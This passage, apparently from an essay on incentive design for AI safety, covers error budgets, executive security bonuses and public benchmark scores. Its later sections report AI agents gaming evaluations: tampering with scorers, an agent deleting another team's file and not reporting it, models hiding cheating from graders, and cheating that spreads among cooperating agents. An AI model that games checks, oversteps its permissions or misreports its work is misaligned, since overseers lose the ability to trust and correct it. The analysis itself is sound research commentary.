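A guardrail protects whatever the company chooses, which may not be safety. Facebook in effect had one that protected MSI, its engagement score, from attempts to reduce harm.

### Google's error budget

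A guardrail applies to one update at a time, while an error budget covers all failures over a period. The company agrees in advance on how much failure to allow, and new releases stop when a team has used up that amount. Google developed error budgets for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. According to Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, changes to a service cause roughly 70 per cent of outages, so developers who want to release features are often at odds with the engineers who have to handle the failures.

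The error budget is 100 per cent minus the reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may fail for 0.1 per cent of the time, which is 43.2 minutes in 30 days. If the team counts requests instead, it may have 1,000 errors in every million requests.

Suppose the service goes down for 25 minutes on 3 June and 20 minutes on 17 June. The total of 45 minutes exceeds the 43.2-minute budget, so releases stop. If the company always counts the previous 30 days, the 3 June outage drops out of the total on 3 July, and the team can release again with 23.2 minutes left, after a freeze of 16 days. Google Cloud (2018) suggests waiting until a team has recovered about 20 per cent of its budget, nearly nine minutes here, so that a small fault doesn't immediately stop releases again.

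In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that 100 per cent reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything, because each further gain takes much more effort and does less for users. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* advises that a team should ideally use its whole error budget on the risks of launching quickly. Developers then have a selfish reason to be careful. A faulty release that goes to everyone for an hour uses 60 minutes of the budget, but the same release to 1 per cent of users uses only 0.6 minutes.

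The budget is therefore a shared metric, a target that both developers and reliability engineers answer for. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, it eliminates the structural tension between them. That seems too strong, since they can still argue about the target and about when to make an exception. Google Cloud acknowledged that an outage that used a month's budget in one day would mean a month without releases, and that this "may not be acceptable" in practice. It recommended that the team at least slow its releases drastically, so teams are most likely to relax the rule after the worst failures.

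### A budget for harmful answers

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and its developer wants 99.99 per cent of them to be free of harmful content. That target allows a budget of 30,000 harmful answers over 30 days. The chatbot normally gives 600 a day, or 18,000 over the period, which leaves 12,000 to spare. A careless update then raises the daily number to 3,000. The extra 2,400 a day use up the spare 12,000 in five days, and the product team loses its next launch.

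This would appeal to the ethics staff who told researchers that they had to plead for engineers' time. The product team would have its own reason to look for harm before a launch, and a clear number to meet, which engineers had asked for and often not received.

But a server records most of its own failures, while staff have to look for harmful answers. If they read 20,000 random answers a month, they would find two harmful ones on average when the rate is exactly at the limit. If the true rate were twice the limit, they would still find two or fewer about 24 per cent of the time, so the company could use double its error budget without knowing.

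Stopping releases makes services more reliable because changes cause most outages, but it may not do much to reduce harmful answers. These can become more common without any change to the model, for instance when users discover a new way around its safeguards, and the next release may contain the repair. An exception for safety repairs would solve this, but it would give every team a reason to describe its release as a safety repair.

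Outages are also fairly alike, and most users carry on as before once the service returns, though some can't, such as a patient who needed it during an emergency. Harmful answers range from an insult to advice that contributes to a death. If each uses one unit of the budget, the count is nearly meaningless. The company could weight them by severity, perhaps one unit for an insult and 10,000 for a death, but a monthly budget of 30,000 would then allow three deaths, and few executives would sign such a policy.

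Even without weights, an error budget may seem to permit harm. A team with 12,000 units left at the end of the month could reasonably spend them if they were seconds of downtime, but it should not look for a way to use up 12,000 harmful answers.

The argument for an error budget is that any chatbot with millions of users will sometimes hurt somebody, so a company that releases one accepts some rate of harm even if it never writes the rate down. Regulators and users can at least criticise a written number. A target of zero may lead to a product that refuses almost everything, or managers may quietly ignore it.

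These are good reasons to set an error budget for frequent, minor faults that people can easily correct, such as needless refusals. For severe harm, a company can still estimate the risk before release, but it should investigate every case it finds, however few there are. It should never use the remaining error budget to justify shipping a serious fault that staff already know about.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

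In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in meeting security plans and milestones. The company had suffered several breaches, including a 2023 intrusion into its Exchange email service. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft promised to put security ahead of all other features as part of its Secure Future Initiative.

One-third of the "individual performance" part of executives' bonuses would depend on a review of their security work, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*. The board's compensation committee would carry out the review with advice from an independent third party.

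This may not be much money. If half of an executive's bonus depended on individual performance, a sixth of the bonus would depend on security, and executives also receive salaries and shares. The method is better than a payment for each repaired flaw in one respect, because an executive can't earn more simply by raising a count. A modest reward based on judgement also suits work that is hard to measure, as the two-task model suggests. But the committee needs honest information about what went wrong, and much of it will come from the people whose bonuses are at stake.

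Every Microsoft employee now also has a "Security Core Priority" tied to their performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. CIO Dive reported that by April 2025 the company had given a secure design toolkit to 22,000 employees involved in product development.

Later progress reports mostly describe completed work. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that November, reported steady progress in every area. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reported that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, and if that number hasn't changed, Microsoft's summary gives no status for the other ten.

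The reports are evidence that Microsoft did much of what it planned. They can't show how much the change in pay contributed, partly because every employee got the new appraisal, which left no comparison group. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Thurrott thought the company seemed sincere but was sceptical of its larger claims for the programme. He pointed out that Microsoft had halted development of its main software platforms for a security effort 22 years earlier and had not done so this time. A halt gives engineers time for security work, whereas adding security to their appraisals may only give them more to finish by the same deadlines.

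### Why a count of repaired flaws proves little

The number of security flaws that Microsoft fixes does not reliably measure the programme's success, because it depends on how many flaws the software contains and how hard people look for them. Microsoft says that attackers use advanced AI models to discover flaws and that the company uses AI to find and repair them faster. The count will therefore rise even if engineers write the same code as before.

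The table shows three invented cases in which the company repairs every flaw that it finds.

| Case | Flaws in the software | Share found | Flaws repaired | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change in pay | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Better code, thorough AI search | 800 | 75% | 600 | 200 |
| Worse code, less thorough AI search | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 900 |

Repairs triple in both later cases, although the software becomes much safer in one and more dangerous in the other. A critic could cite the 600 repairs as proof of careless engineering, and the company could cite them as proof of diligence.

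An outside team could better estimate whether new code is becoming more secure by searching a sample each year with the same tools for the same number of hours. The company could also report how long serious flaws stay open after discovery. Even a count of successful attacks has become harder to interpret, because attackers are improving too.

A security bonus at Microsoft would not have covered the hostile replies from its Bing chatbot. A developer that tied pay to such harms would depend heavily on staff to report them. Suppose 40 incidents happen in a year and staff report 30. If managers earn a bonus for fewer reports, the number reported could fall to 15 while 40 incidents still happen. It would be safer to reward staff for finding and reporting harm, and to judge managers by how quickly they respond.

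The effect of a safety bonus also depends on what else staff earn. An engineer with $2 million of shares gains $40,000 if a successful launch raises the company's value by 2 per cent. A $10,000 bonus for careful testing would not reverse that incentive, though it could still matter to someone who wanted to do the testing anyway. Paying the bonus two years later would let the company take account of harms that appear slowly.

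### An experiment on AI engineers

A company that changes everyone's incentives at once learns little about their effect. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reported an experiment that randomly varied incentives among about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application. They then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose true scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in total.

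The researchers divided the engineers into four groups. One received representative training data, and the other three received data skewed against women. Of those three, one got only the data, one also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short technical guide to correcting the data.

In *Biased Programmers?*, the researchers also varied the rewards within every group. According to the registered plan (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), students had to reach one of two accuracy thresholds to pass the assignment, and could earn one of two levels of extra credit for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The rewards were for accuracy, but the researchers tested every program on a representative sample, so bias made a program less accurate and an engineer whose program was wrong about women lost marks.

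Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in the engineers' behaviour, because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. This makes sense, since an extra hour of work achieves more with good data.

The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic. If a program underestimates women by five points on average, with large errors in both directions, a more careful engineer may reduce the scatter without changing the five-point average. The technical guide reduced bias when engineers understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

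The experiment also tested whether a different mix of engineers would write fairer programs. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote fairer ones. But two men's programs tended to make similar errors, and averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program improved accuracy.

The results suggest that a bonus for reducing harm will achieve more in a product team if the company first pays for good data about the people its product might hurt. They also suggest that training can disappoint even when its advice is right.

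This is early evidence, and the setting was much simpler than an AI company's. The students had a median of about eight months' work experience, and the researchers recruited 60 freelancers instead of the 200 software developers they had planned for. The engineers had no product manager or launch date. Their task also had a known right answer, while a company that wants to reduce emotional dependence has to decide what to measure before it can reward anyone.

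### Gray Swan's public scores

An outside organisation can supply a safety measure that a product team lacks. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety scores. One test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score averages the share of runs in which each agent cheated.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

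| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates carried over to real work, an agent that did 250 tasks a week would cheat on two at the lowest rate and 157 at the highest. Small differences between rates are much less meaningful. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be mostly due to chance.

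A public score could work well as a metric shared by safety staff and product managers. Safety staff would have a number that customers also see, and a product manager could gain sales by improving it. The developer can't quietly move the pass mark or leave out a bad result. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the scores will lead companies to compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

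A single score would give a company a narrow view. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best against hidden instructions from attackers, but all the Gemini 4 models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and manipulative design, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 and 30.7 per cent respectively. A developer that tied bonuses only to the cheating score would give its staff little reason to work on the other problems.

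### What happens when developers train towards a score

Training a model to cheat less is worthwhile in itself. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private, so developers can't train on the exact questions. They can write similar ones, and a better score will be good news if the model learns from them to do its work honestly.

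A lower score can also mean that a model has learned to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of runs and graders catch nine cases out of ten, so the score is 18 per cent. Training that cut cheating to 5 per cent of runs would lower the score to 4.5 per cent. Customers would see the same score if training left cheating at 20 per cent but made graders miss more than three-quarters of it.

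Some evidence suggests that stricter instructions can change how AI models cheat, as well as how often. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the models that still cheated relied more on other methods, and four models cheated more often after a warning. These models received instructions rather than further training, so the study shows only that such a shift in methods can happen.

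Developers can even improve a score by luck. Suppose a company has five versions of a model that all cheat as often as Claude Opus 5.5 appears to, and a private test about as noisy as Gray Swan's. If it releases the version that scores best, that version's measured cheating rate will average about 2 per cent instead of 4.1, although it cheats just as often as the others. Testing the chosen version again would correct the error.

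Scores for single agents may also not reflect how agents behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent copied a cheat that the team had accepted. Rejection by an AI reviewer offered limited protection, as 34 per cent of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

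Even a very low individual rate may therefore be too high for a large team. If each of 100 agents has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one will cheat is 55 per cent, and the others may then follow. Vaid's tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two results can't simply be combined. But the danger is a practical one, because before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer, according to Faisal.

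Several independent tests would be harder to game than one. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's own capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the cheating rate for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, at 14.1 per cent. If a model improved on Gray Swan's test but not on AISI's, its developer could reasonably suspect that it had trained the model for a particular kind of scenario.

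The testers need to stay independent too. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales could make the company reluctant to offend customers and could help customers learn what its test scenarios are like.

Developers should also compare the public score with what they see in real use. If a model's score falls from 18 to 4.5 per cent but staff who read a random sample of its finished work find as much cheating as before, the company has improved only the score and should not pay bonuses for it.
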